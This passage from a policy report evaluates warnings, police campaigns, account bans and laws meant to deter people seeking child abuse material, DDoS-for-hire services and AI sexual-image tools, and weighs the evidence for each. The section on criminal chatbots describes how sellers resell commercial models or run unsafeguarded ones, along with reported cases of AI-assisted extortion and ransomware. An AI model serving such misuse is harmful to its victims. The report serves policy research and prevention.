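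The scores may reflect language more than law. Steel used only English search terms, including the harmless ones that served as the baseline. Someone in Sweden who searches for the weather in Swedish but for pornography in English would therefore seem unusually interested in pornography. Canada, where most people search in English for everything, had by far the lowest score among the ten countries with the most CSAM searches on Google.

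Arrest figures don't settle whether penalties reduce demand, because they depend so much on police effort. Janis Wolak, David Finkelhor and Kimberly Mitchell estimated in *Trends in Arrests for Child Pornography Possession* (2012) that American police made 4,901 arrests for possession in 2009, up from 1,713 in 2000, but nobody knows how many people were viewing the material in either year.

Reoffending data look more promising, because few convicted image offenders are caught again. Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin (2011) pooled follow-up studies of 2,630 men with online sexual offences. Within about one and a half to six years, the authorities had caught 3.4 percent of them for a new image offence and 2 percent for a new sexual offence against a person. But there is no comparison group of unpunished men, and the figures miss anyone who went back to viewing without being detected.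 Supervision after arrest might also explain a low reoffending rate as much as fear of another conviction does. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, people interviewed after their arrest described relatives and others installing monitoring software and setting passwords.

Most participants in the same interviews had never come across a deterrence message, and the rest had closed the page or ignored the message. These responses are weak evidence of how well messages work in general, because anyone whom a warning or the fear of prison had stopped was unlikely to end up in a sample of arrested people.

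A possession offence may also discourage people from getting help to stop. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which a considerable share of CSAM users say they are willing to change. Stigma and fear of the legal consequences keep many of them from asking for help. The penalty's net effect depends on how many people it deters from viewing and how many it deters from seeking treatment, and no study has counted either group.

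US states once banned possession of CSAM at different times, which is the kind of staggered change that researchers need. When the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's ban in 1990, it counted 19 states with similar laws. But that was before the web, and nobody was measuring how much CSAM people viewed in any state. By the time researchers could use search data as a measure, possession was illegal nationwide. Some governments are now extending these offences to AI-made images, which may give researchers another chance. A later section covers those laws.

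### Randomised trials on decoy websites

Warnings are easier to test than penalties. Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues ran a series of randomised trials on fake websites. Offering CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they advertised "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention programmes, research suggests this type of pornography can be a pathway to CSAM.

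The researchers built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit and used social media advertising to draw Australian men aged 18 to 30 to it. The men didn't know they were in an experiment. The site carried a fake advertisement for a pornography site, "Just Barely Legal". The researchers randomly sent men who clicked on it either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. The entrance page had "enter" and "exit" buttons, and pressing "enter" led to a notice that the site was down for maintenance. The researchers counted how many men tried to enter.

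Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) wrote four warnings for the trial reported in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*. Two were about harm, one to the viewer and one to the women shown. Of the other two, one said that police may use IP addresses to track users, and one said that viewing the material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial that used the same bait but added messages about getting help. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used a decoy site called "Swap My Babe", which promised free pornography to men who uploaded their own sexual images of a woman. The site's warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

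| Trial and message | Men | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| **2021, "barely legal" site** | | |
| No warning | 100 | 73% |
| Harm to viewers, or to the women shown | 74 and 65 | up to 62% |
| Police may trace IP addresses | 81 | about 51% |
| May be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| **2022, image-swapping site** | | |
| No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Sharing is a crime, text only | 177 | 43% |
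| Same text with an animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
| **2024, "barely legal" site** | | |
| No warning | 100 | about three quarters |
| Deterrent message with an image | 117 | 35% |
| Help message, text only | 120 | about 40% |
| Help message with an image | 137 | 47% |

(The odds ratios that the researchers published imply the two "about" percentages for warned men, and subtraction gives the size of the animation group.)

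These are large effects for a few lines of text, and random assignment rules out the possibility that the warned men were less interested to begin with. But the samples are small, so the true size of the 2021 drop, measured as 73 to 48 percent, could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 points. The five-point gap between the text and the animation in 2022 could easily be due to chance.

Part of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the wording. Warned men had to dismiss a full-screen page that the control group never saw, and any extra step makes some visitors leave. The 2021 trial didn't show any group a neutral page, so it can't separate the two effects. Its least effective message still cut entry by 11 percentage points, and according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the effects of the two harm messages weren't statistically reliable. The legal warnings did better, so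 the wording probably does matter.

The 2021 and 2024 results may also not be fully independent. Both papers report a control group of 100 men, and the 2024 odds ratios imply that about 73 percent of that group tried to enter, the same share as in the 2021 paper. If the two papers share one control group, and those men were unusually likely to try to enter, both papers would overstate the effects.

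These men differ more from people who look for CSAM. Someone who clicks on an advertisement on a fitness site is acting on impulse, and "barely legal" pornography with adult models is lawful in many places. A person who types an explicit search for abuse images already knows they are illegal. The trials also stopped tracking a man once he declined to enter, so one who left to find similar pornography on a real site counted as a success.

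### The fall in searches in 2013

In July 2013 the British prime minister publicly called on Google and Microsoft to stop people from finding CSAM through their search engines. In November both companies announced that they were removing such content from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings. Steel used Google's public search-volume data to track 72 terms closely tied to CSAM. Searches for them fell by 67 percent in about a year, while searches for adult pornography held steady.

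The drop began in July, four months before the companies announced the warnings, so the warnings can't have started it. Steel dates the technical controls to the middle of 2013 in one place and to November in another, so their timing is unclear. The publicity alone may have frightened people. Edward Snowden's first leaks about American internet surveillance, published in June, may also have made some people more careful about what they typed.

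Even if the companies' changes caused most of the fall, Steel's data reflect both a supply-side control and a demand-side one. People who find nothing stop looking, with or without a warning. Slang for this material also changes, and about a fifth of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014, but such a gradual change wouldn't produce a sudden drop in one month.

Steel checked whether people had switched to Yandex, the most obvious alternative search engine, which had not taken similar steps. Searches there for the same terms neither fell nor rose after July 2013. Google handled far more searches, so even a small share of its users moving to Yandex would probably have produced a visible rise. This is fairly good evidence that people didn't switch to Yandex. Steel accepts that people may have moved to file-sharing networks or to Tor, a network that hides its users' identities and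 locations, where neither company's data would show them.

### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to British users who searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse material. On 11 March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot that told these users their search was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. The chatbot gave prewritten answers and didn't use generative AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, another British charity, developed it with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's summary, *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, more than 28,000 banned terms can trigger the chatbot.

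*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the chatbot's operation up to the end of August 2023. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, although the partners' counts conflict. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 2.77 million appearances over the whole period, while data from Aylo, which owns Pornhub, showed 2.79 million in only 12 months of it.

That export covered 2.18 million sessions with at least one warning. Almost 82 percent of them contained only one, and Scanlan and colleagues call these the "desist" group. But the study had no control group of people who made the same searches without seeing a warning, so nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway. Some of the banned terms are ambiguous, and a person who typed one by accident had no reason to repeat it. If, for example, 80 percent of sessions would have contained only one such search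 without a warning, the warning changed the outcome in about 2 percent of sessions.

The study also counted sessions rather than people. A session was the activity that one browser cookie recorded, which could last a few minutes or several months, and a new device or a private window started another. Someone who triggered one warning on a phone and another on a laptop would count twice in the desist group. Someone who replaced a banned word with one that wasn't on the list would also count in that group.

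Scanlan and colleagues had evidence besides the 82 percent. CSAM searches declined as a share of all searches on the British site over the two years to mid-2023. The site switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023 but left the written warning in place, so they could compare three Julys.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
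| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The pattern is consistent with the chatbot deterring people, and the return to a higher rate when it disappeared is better evidence than the downward trend alone. But the months are a year apart, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the weeks before the chatbot went offline. When the chatbot came back in August 2023, the rate of CSAM searches did not differ significantly from the rate in the original warning-only period. That last period was short, so the result may mean little, but it fits poorly with the claim of a lasting effect. The evaluators also had no data from before February 2021, so they couldn't estimate the written warning's effect.

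Very few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for more information, about one for every 1,700 times it appeared, and users clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times. The helpline traced 68 calls and chats to the chatbot, from 46 people. Some were distressed and feared that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so they could carry on. Interest fell most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because many of the "new" sessions came from people who had already seen the message.

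Most users who triggered a warning stayed on Pornhub and went on to watch legal videos, which is benign displacement if they would otherwise have kept looking for CSAM. Scanlan and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of them also looked for CSAM on other sites or on the dark web.

### Google's new warning

Google has shown a box above the results of CSAM-related searches since 2013. Between August 2024 and January 2025 it appeared for about 20 million searches a month, including innocent ones, such as those about news stories. In most countries the box stated that the material was illegal and explained how to report it. In February 2025 Google replaced it with a version that stressed the consequences of looking for CSAM and offered confidential help, with buttons for a local helpline.

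*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with difference-in-differences. The affected group was 696,653 search sessions from nine countries that received the new box on 12 February, including the United States, Germany, France and Australia. The comparison group was 371,673 sessions from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but showed no box before or after that date. Every session contained at least one search that Google's software had classified as seeking CSAM, and the outcome was whether the same session contained another.

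The share of sessions with a CSAM search that went on to a second one fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 5.0. The fall was 5.6 points in a version that kept only the European countries and the same comparison group. The effect outside Europe must therefore have been smaller, at roughly 2 points for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together if every session counts equally.

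A third version compared people within the same countries, such as those searching in English and those searching in Spanish in the United States, because Google hadn't translated the new box into every language. This would have removed the effect of national news and laws. But repeat searches in the two groups were already following different trends before the launch, so Umbach and colleagues abandoned the comparison. This difference doesn't show that the new box had no effect.

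The main comparison passed the same test, but with only about three weeks of earlier data, which is too little to detect anything except a large difference in trends. Google's rules on keeping sensitive data prevented a longer comparison. The timing of the effect is also a little odd. The new box replaced the old one on a single day, and the outcome is what people do minutes or hours after seeing it, so most of the effect should have appeared at once. Instead, the fall became statistically significant after about two weeks and levelled off around the seventh week. People who returned may have needed to see the message more than once, or trends in the two groups of countries may have been diverging for other reasons.

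News stories caused at least one such disturbance. In late March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician over CSAM, and searches for related terms jumped in Denmark. Curious people tend to search once and stop, so a jump like this lowers the repeat rate in a comparison country such as Denmark and hides part of the effect. A similar scandal in an affected country would have exaggerated the effect.

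The estimate measures the gain from replacing an old message with a better one, not the effect of introducing a warning where Google had none or removing the one it has. The study also follows users only to the end of the session. As Umbach and colleagues acknowledge, the data can't distinguish a user who gave up from one who read the box, closed Google and opened a Tor browser. They recommend that companies introduce future warnings through randomised trials. Google could easily have done this by showing the new box to half its users in each country. It had reasons for launching the box everywhere at once, but doing so made the study weaker than its data could have supported.

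### Whether warned people seek help

About 5,000 sessions in the sample from Google's nine countries, or only 0.73 percent, included a click on a helpline button. The rate after the launch may be slightly higher if the sample includes the earlier weeks, when most users had no such button. In Britain, where the old box already had a helpline button, the new design raised the share from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. Helplines in five countries also recorded more visitors, from about one extra a day in Ireland to 58 in Germany, although the German figure is very uncertain. These figures exclude people who dialled a helpline themselves.

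Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, has had a much higher response to its warnings. It blocks sexual searches, because they are closely associated with CSAM on that service, and shows a page that links to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days from September 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues rotated nine messages on this page. Eight combined a theme (the law, harm to children, self-control or the searcher's own distress) with a positive or negative slant, and the ninth described the programme. On every tenth day, the site picked one of the nine at random for each warning.

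On those random days, 12.2 percent of the neutral messages led to a click on the help link. All eight other messages did better. The most effective message said that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm that children suffer, and its odds ratio of 1.76 implies a click rate of nearly 20 percent. Messages about the searcher's distress increased clicks the least. In an earlier survey, people had rated messages about harm as better at deterring people than at encouraging them to seek help, so opinions about warnings are a poor guide to how people respond to them.

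This is the only experiment here that randomised messages among people searching for CSAM, and it is good evidence that wording affects clicks. The statistics probably overstate its precision, because Ahmia doesn't track individuals and the analysis would count 20 warnings shown to one person as 20 separate observations. The click rate may have been higher than Google's because of the page more than the message, since a blocked search on Ahmia leaves users with little else to click on.

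The redesigned warnings did not detectably change how often people searched for CSAM. The odds that a search would trigger a warning were 8 percent lower after the launch, but the data are consistent with anything from a 25 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already achieved the easier reductions, since CSAM searches on Ahmia had dropped by 57.7 percent between 2017 and 2024 while the site's total traffic doubled. Threats may also deter people less on Tor, where users believe, with some reason, that the police can't trace them. Like Google's study, the experiment compared new warnings with an old one, so it doesn't show that warnings fail to deter people on Tor.

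Getting more people to click through to help is worthwhile if the help works. Johanna Lätth and colleagues (2022) recruited CSAM users on the dark web for a randomised trial of online therapy, and those who received it reported a larger drop in viewing than those who received a placebo. But most people who click on a link never finish a course, and neither Google nor Ahmia could see what happened after the click. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept Impact Report* (2026) says that nearly 700,000 people have clicked through from the charity's warnings to seek support. That figure shows that the messages reach many people, but it doesn't show what happened after they clicked, and it has no comparison group.

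### Intimate images of adults and AI tools

Fewer researchers have looked at warnings for people who seek non-consensual intimate images of adults, which make up most of what nudification tools produce. Nagaraj Rao and Thakur (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Search*, examine messages that search engines and social media sites could show to people looking for such images, whether real or AI-made. They argue that searching deserves more attention because it can lead people to share or create the images, or to see them as normal. The work came out of a group that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, set up with technology companies and survivors' groups. The center's *November U.S. Newsletter* (2025) describes deterrence messages as one part of a solution that has already worked for other types of content.

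Warnings have succeeded mostly with searches for CSAM, and they are harder to target when the images are of adults. Someone searching for a nude picture of an actress might want a film scene that she agreed to or a deepfake, and the search terms may be identical. A search engine that warned everyone would mostly interrupt people who were doing nothing wrong, and they might learn to ignore the message. Searches for tools that make deepfakes are less ambiguous, which supports the warnings that 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to show in 2025. Pornhub already shows deterrence messages for some terms that suggest an interest in non-consensual images, but the reThink evaluation measured only the CSAM searches.

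The closest thing to a trial is the "Swap My Babe" experiment, in which a warning cut the share of men who tried to enter the site from 60 percent to 43 percent. These men were apparently willing to trade sexual pictures of a woman for free pornography. But the warning told them it was a crime to share images of people who look under 18 and didn't mention consent, so the result can't show whether men would respond to a message about an adult woman's rights.

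No published trial appears to have tested warnings on users of AI image generators. Civitai has shown an alert to people who request deepfakes (covered in a later section), but without a randomised comparison. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation lists "emerging AI platforms" among the places where companies now use warnings, but gives no evidence of the warnings' effects.

A trial of warning messages would not be hard to design. In *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, researchers used data from the Japanese internet company CyberAgent to identify players at high risk of grooming others online or being groomed, and randomly assigned warnings among them. They reported lower risks of sexual abuse for female users. An AI company could do the same with people whose requests for sexual images it has refused, since it already has their accounts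 and the text of their requests. The company could see whether they tried again on its own service, but researchers would also need outside data to learn whether they went to a nudification site instead.

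## Police campaigns and account bans aimed at buyers of cybercrime services

DDoS-for-hire websites, known as booters, sell distributed denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with junk traffic. A subscription often costs $10 to $20 a month and requires no technical skill, and many buyers are young people who want to disconnect a rival from an online game.

Booters are therefore a closer parallel to AI misuse services than brothels or drug dealers are. They are also easier to study, because researchers can record many of the attacks as they happen. The resulting attack counts don't depend on what buyers admit in surveys or on how hard the police are looking.

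Buying a denial-of-service attack is illegal in most countries, but police usually pursue the people who run the sites, partly because they believe most customers are minors. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes two early exceptions. In August 2015, British police arrested six customers of LizardStresser, a booter (a site selling such attacks), and visited about 50 other people who had registered there. Registering is not an offence in Britain, so the visits reached people whom prosecutors could not have charged. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in an operation against booter users.

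### Search advertisements in Britain

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

Collier and colleagues measured attacks with decoy servers set up to look like the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic. A decoy records the address of the intended victim but can't identify the customer who ordered the attack, so they compared attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones, assuming that people mostly attack targets in their own country.

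The study set each country's attack count at 100 in June 2016 and fitted a straight line to its growth. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. A simple difference-in-differences gives (−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8. That slightly overstates the effect, because British attacks had been growing at only 60 percent of the American rate. If that ratio had held, the British slope would have been about 4.1, which is 4.2 above the actual slope.

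British attacks stayed flat until August, then spiked and began to grow again. Collier and colleagues conclude that while the advertisements ran, they kept new customers out of the market. They think the advertisements worked by correcting many booter users' belief that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, not by making people fear punishment. This explanation is closer to the norm argument than to the expected-penalty one, and it implies that such a campaign would do less where buyers already know they are breaking the law.

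The result comes from one country, though, and the advertisements may not be its only cause. On 19 December 2017, just before they began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a large booter called vDOS. Collier and colleagues estimate that British attacks fell by 20 percent for three weeks after the sentence. That drop was too short to explain six months of flat attack numbers, but the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops, which could have contributed throughout.

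### Arrests and closures

The same study estimated how the number of attacks changed after several actions against sellers. The table lists the five actions that coincided with a significant worldwide drop.

| Event | All countries | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% for 13 weeks | −48% for 15 weeks |
| vDOS sentence (December 2017) | −24% for 3 weeks | −20% for 3 weeks |
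| Police close the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | −21% for 3 weeks | −10%, not significant |
| Sentence for an author of Mirai, an attack tool (October 2018) | −40% for 8 weeks | −27% for 2 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains (December 2018) | −32% for 10 weeks | −27% for 9 weeks |

The closures that made it hard to find any working booter had the longest effects. Court sentences had no consistent effect, and Collier and colleagues suspect that the drop after the Mirai sentence was caused by other disruptions at the time.

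These estimates probably overstate the effect of police action slightly. The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell below the expected level, gave each period its own variable in the model, and then matched the periods to events. Their timeline lists a dozen police actions, court cases and similar events in just under three years, so almost any dip would fall close to one of them. The differences between countries are more convincing evidence. The Webstresser closure had no significant effect in Russia, which rarely extradites suspects, while attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

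The study can't isolate the effect of arresting customers because the December 2016 operation took place during the 13-week slump that followed the HackForums closure.

### Seven campaigns in six other countries

Dutch police copied the British advertisements in 2021, and five other countries joined them that winter. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven of these campaigns using decoy data from the same Cambridge research centre. The study compared each country with three or four European countries that ran no advertisements. The table shows its estimates as percentages, with ranges based on the standard errors and the small number of countries in each comparison.

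| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 2021 | +6% | −24% to +46% |
| Netherlands, autumn 2021 | +30% | +4% to +61% |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | −52% to +12% |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | −41% to +121% |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | −53% to +81% |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | −55% to −10% |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | −31% to +55% |

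Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the campaigns were not clearly effective, and the simple average of the seven changes in the table is a fall of about 2 percent. But the ranges are so wide that this is weak evidence that the campaigns failed. Six of the seven ranges include a fall of 20 percent, which would be an excellent result for search advertising.

The two significant results deserve little weight. It is hard to see why a warning would raise attacks by 30 percent, and the autumn campaign in the Netherlands came so soon after the first that there was hardly a normal period to compare it with. In Portugal the overall estimate is negative, but most of the weekly estimates are positive because the baseline week was unusually quiet. The five winter campaigns ran over the same months and shared most of their comparison countries, so they are not five independent tests.

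Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest several reasons why they did not reproduce the British result. British police were also visiting people at home. The British advertisements were all about the law, whereas some later ones appealed to gamers' feelings, for instance by pointing out that an attack stops friends from playing. The original finding may also not be robust. The later campaigns differed in other ways too. The winter ones also covered hacking and spying software, and Google suspended the Norwegian one early for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

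Their paper also raises a problem for the British study. In leaked records from one booter, customers in the Netherlands had ordered only 48 percent of the attacks on Dutch targets. If half the attacks on Britain also came from abroad, where nobody saw the advertisements, foreign orders alone would have kept the British slope at about 2. For the total to go flat, domestic orders would have had to fall about as fast as foreign orders rose, so existing customers must have cut back, in addition to any newcomers staying away. One booter's Dutch records are not enough to determine whether the British campaign was more powerful than its evaluators thought, a smaller share of attacks on Britain came from abroad than assumed here, or something else held the numbers down.

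### After the December 2022 takedown

In December 2022 the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. This operation, part of a long-running campaign called PowerOFF, also targeted customers. The NCA set up fake booters that collected registrations and then showed a warning, and its officers visited a few of the people who had signed up. British and Dutch police bought search advertisements and posted messages in hacking forums and chat channels.

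Vu and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw, so they could watch customers arrive. Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters hit in the second wave returned. But customers didn't return with them. Traffic to the revived sites was 80 to 90 percent lower than the originals had enjoyed. (The study's round figures, about 5,000 visits a day against 20,000 to 25,000 before, imply a slightly smaller drop.)

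Attacks fell much less. Four separate sources (two networks of decoys, a security company's alerts and the booters' own published totals) showed a significant fall after the first wave of takedowns. Vu and colleagues estimate the fall at 20 to 40 percent. It lasted about six weeks at most, and the second wave had no clear effect. Christmas may explain part of the fall after the first wave, because two of the four sources also showed a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

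The number of attacks recovered, but visits to the seized brands did not. Customers must have either gone elsewhere or ordered more attacks in smaller numbers of buyers. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves. New small sites made up most of the recovery, which is displacement by supplier.

About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them, so a lot of customers already knew where else to look. Only about 2 percent of visits came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, so police could hope to identify many of the customers. Identifying the CSAM searchers on Tor would be much harder.

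The fake booters targeted customers who had just lost a supplier and were looking for a new one. They drew 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave. On their busiest day, they drew about a third as many visits as the seized and revived sites combined. Interest collapsed within about a week. Visit counts don't show the most important figure, which is how many people registered, saw the warning and stopped.

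The operation may have changed attitudes. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users now rarely described booters as legal and that some expected arrest, whereas five years earlier they had mostly mocked the skills of the British police. But few posts were about arrest, and HackForums had by then moved on to fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. Its remaining members may not be typical booter customers.

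An older intervention, PayPal's closure of many booters' accounts, provides evidence of how individual customers respond when a control makes it harder to pay. A study by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, cited by Collier and colleagues, used the leaked vDOS database and found that only 11 percent of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor that still accepted PayPal, and vDOS probably stayed profitable. But the result suggests that a modest inconvenience stops many casual buyers from using a particular site, even when another way to pay is available.

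### 75,000 warnings

Operation PowerOFF has since targeted far more customers. In December 2024, police seized 27 more booters and identified 300 users for further action. CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown* reports that in April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to users. They also took down 53 domains, arrested four people and had more than 100 links to booters removed from search results. The seized databases held details of more than 3 million accounts.

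That is about one warning for every 40 accounts, although many accounts may belong to the same person or to someone who never paid for an attack. Even so, a police warning is far more likely than an arrest. The US Justice Department has charged only 12 people in eight years with helping to provide such attacks (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Unlike an advertisement, a letter also shows customers that the police already know who they are. If Nagin is right that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, letters should deter customers more than news of a long prison term does.

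The number of letters sent does not show whether they worked. Police could test this fairly easily, because they had far more accounts than warnings. They could pick recipients at random from the accounts with usable contact details, then check whether warned customers appear less often than unwarned ones in the next database they seize. This would detect people who moved to another booter if police later seized that one too, but it would miss anyone who signed up with different details.

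Police will probably obtain more databases of booter users. In September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had more than 550,000 users, according to one security firm. The department had seized another of the site's domains in 2022.

A fall in the number of attacks may not be the right measure of success. Woollacott (2026), in *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'*, reports that overall attack numbers might be dwindling, partly because of law enforcement, while attacks are getting stronger. If attacks fell by 30 percent and the average attack did 50 percent more harm, total harm would rise by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). However, the stronger attacks come from very large networks of hijacked machines and cloud servers, and the cheap subscriptions that teenagers buy may have little to do with them.

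The NCA also works with young offenders individually. An NCA evaluation found less proven reoffending among participants in its Cyber Prevent programme than among similar offenders outside it, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA finds that its Cyber Prevent reoffending initiative is associated with reduced reoffending rates*. People who cooperate with the programme may have been more likely to stop anyway, and "proven" reoffending excludes offences the police didn't detect.

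### Chatbots sold for fraud and hacking

Like booters, criminal chatbots sell a technical skill to people who lack it. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that write malicious code, phishing emails and scam web pages for paying customers. A customer finds a listing, pays at the seller's online shop, and types requests into a web page or connects their own software to the service.

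Some sellers of these chatbots misuse a commercial model through an AI company's paid interface and resell the answers, while others take a downloadable model with no safeguards and sell access to it under their own brand. Both kinds were still on sale after the study. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two chatbots sold as WormGPT, one running on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, Mistral's downloadable model.

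Whom an account ban can reach depends on whether the seller resells a commercial model or runs a downloadable one. When a seller resells a commercial model, the AI company has one customer, the seller, and knows nothing about the people who pay for the chatbot. Banning that account is a supply-side control, and it may cut off hundreds of buyers at once. Similarly, several small booters disappeared when police closed Webstresser, probably because they had been buying their attacks from it. When a seller runs a downloadable model, there is no account to ban, and only the seller's own records could identify the customers.

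Many people misuse ordinary AI products instead of using criminal chatbots. Because AI companies know these customers, they can ban their accounts as a demand-side control.

### Account bans, identity checks and lawsuits

AI companies have published accounts of such bans since February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups. By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic described two cases in August 2025. One criminal had used its Claude model to help steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another, with little programming skill, had used Claude to write ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic banned both. The second was both a user and a seller, like the nudification customers who earn commission.

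These reports are useful as case histories, but they can't show whether bans reduce misuse. The number of bans is roughly

$B = M \times d$

where $M$ is the number of accounts used for harm and $d$ is the share of them that the company detects. If a company bans 1,000 accounts in one quarter and 2,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled while detection stayed at 10 percent. It may have stayed at 10,000 accounts while detection rose to 20 percent, or it may have halved to 5,000 while detection rose to 40 percent. One person who comes back and is banned again also counts twice. Arrest figures have the same flaw, but police at least face courts and public statistics. Here the company decides what counts as misuse, looks for it and publishes the total.

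The announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic described above also do not include figures on how many banned users gave up, went to a competitor or switched to a downloadable model. A company could measure part of this by tracking the share of conversations in a random sample that break its rules. That share wouldn't rise just because staff searched harder, but it would cover only the company's own service.

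Identity checks apply before misuse happens. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations that build software on its models to verify themselves with a government identity document before using its most advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI also offered fuller access for cybersecurity work to people who verified their identity. These checks make a later ban harder to get around, because the account belongs to an identified person.

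Identity checks also inconvenience honest customers, including those who have no suitable document or don't want to hand one to an AI company. A fall in sign-ups would not show how many people the checks deterred, or how many of those people meant harm.

Microsoft has gone further and sued users. In December 2024 it filed a civil case in Virginia against ten unidentified people, accusing three of running a service that used stolen customer credentials to make forbidden images with Microsoft's AI systems, and seven of being customers of the service. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people it described as developers of the tools, and said the network's users had mostly made fake images of celebrities and sexual images.

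Microsoft's case is unusual as a demand-side control because a private company brought it and most of the publicity went to the suppliers. Microsoft reported that people in the network began to blame one another after it seized their website, which suggests that they were worried. It did not report how many of them stopped.

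## Laws that punish users of AI sexual-image tools, and the police records so far

An AI company can ban only its own customers, while a criminal offence applies whichever service a person uses. Since 2024, several governments have created offences for people who make, order or view AI sexual images, though the laws differ in which acts they punish.

| Law | In force from | Acts it punishes |
|---|---|---|
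| South Korea, sexual deepfakes | October 2024 | Creating, sharing, buying, possessing, saving or watching |
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | Publishing, or threatening to publish |
| England and Wales, intimate deepfakes of adults | 6 February 2026 | Creating or requesting without consent |
| United Kingdom, tools for making them | 2026 | Supplying the tools |

South Korea's law goes furthest. Until 2024, creating a sexual deepfake was a crime there only if the creator meant to distribute it, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*. A 2024 amendment removed that condition. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*, buying, possessing, saving or watching a sexual deepfake now carries up to three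 years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,600), and the maximum prison sentence for making or sharing one rose from five years to seven.

The English offence of requesting covers forum buyers who pay a stranger to make an image, but someone who only watches commits neither new offence. The American act is narrower because it doesn't cover a person who makes a fake nude and never publishes it. Some states go further. Texas, for example, made creating a sexual deepfake of an adult a misdemeanour in 2023.

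Even the Korean law has gaps that users could exploit. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a provincial women's foundation, describes people who post a victim's ordinary photo beside a stranger's sex video so that viewers assume the two are the same person. The deepfake article doesn't cover this. It may also not cover an image of a real person that an AI model generates without editing an original photo. If users switched to either method, victims would be no better off.

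### The argument for punishing viewers

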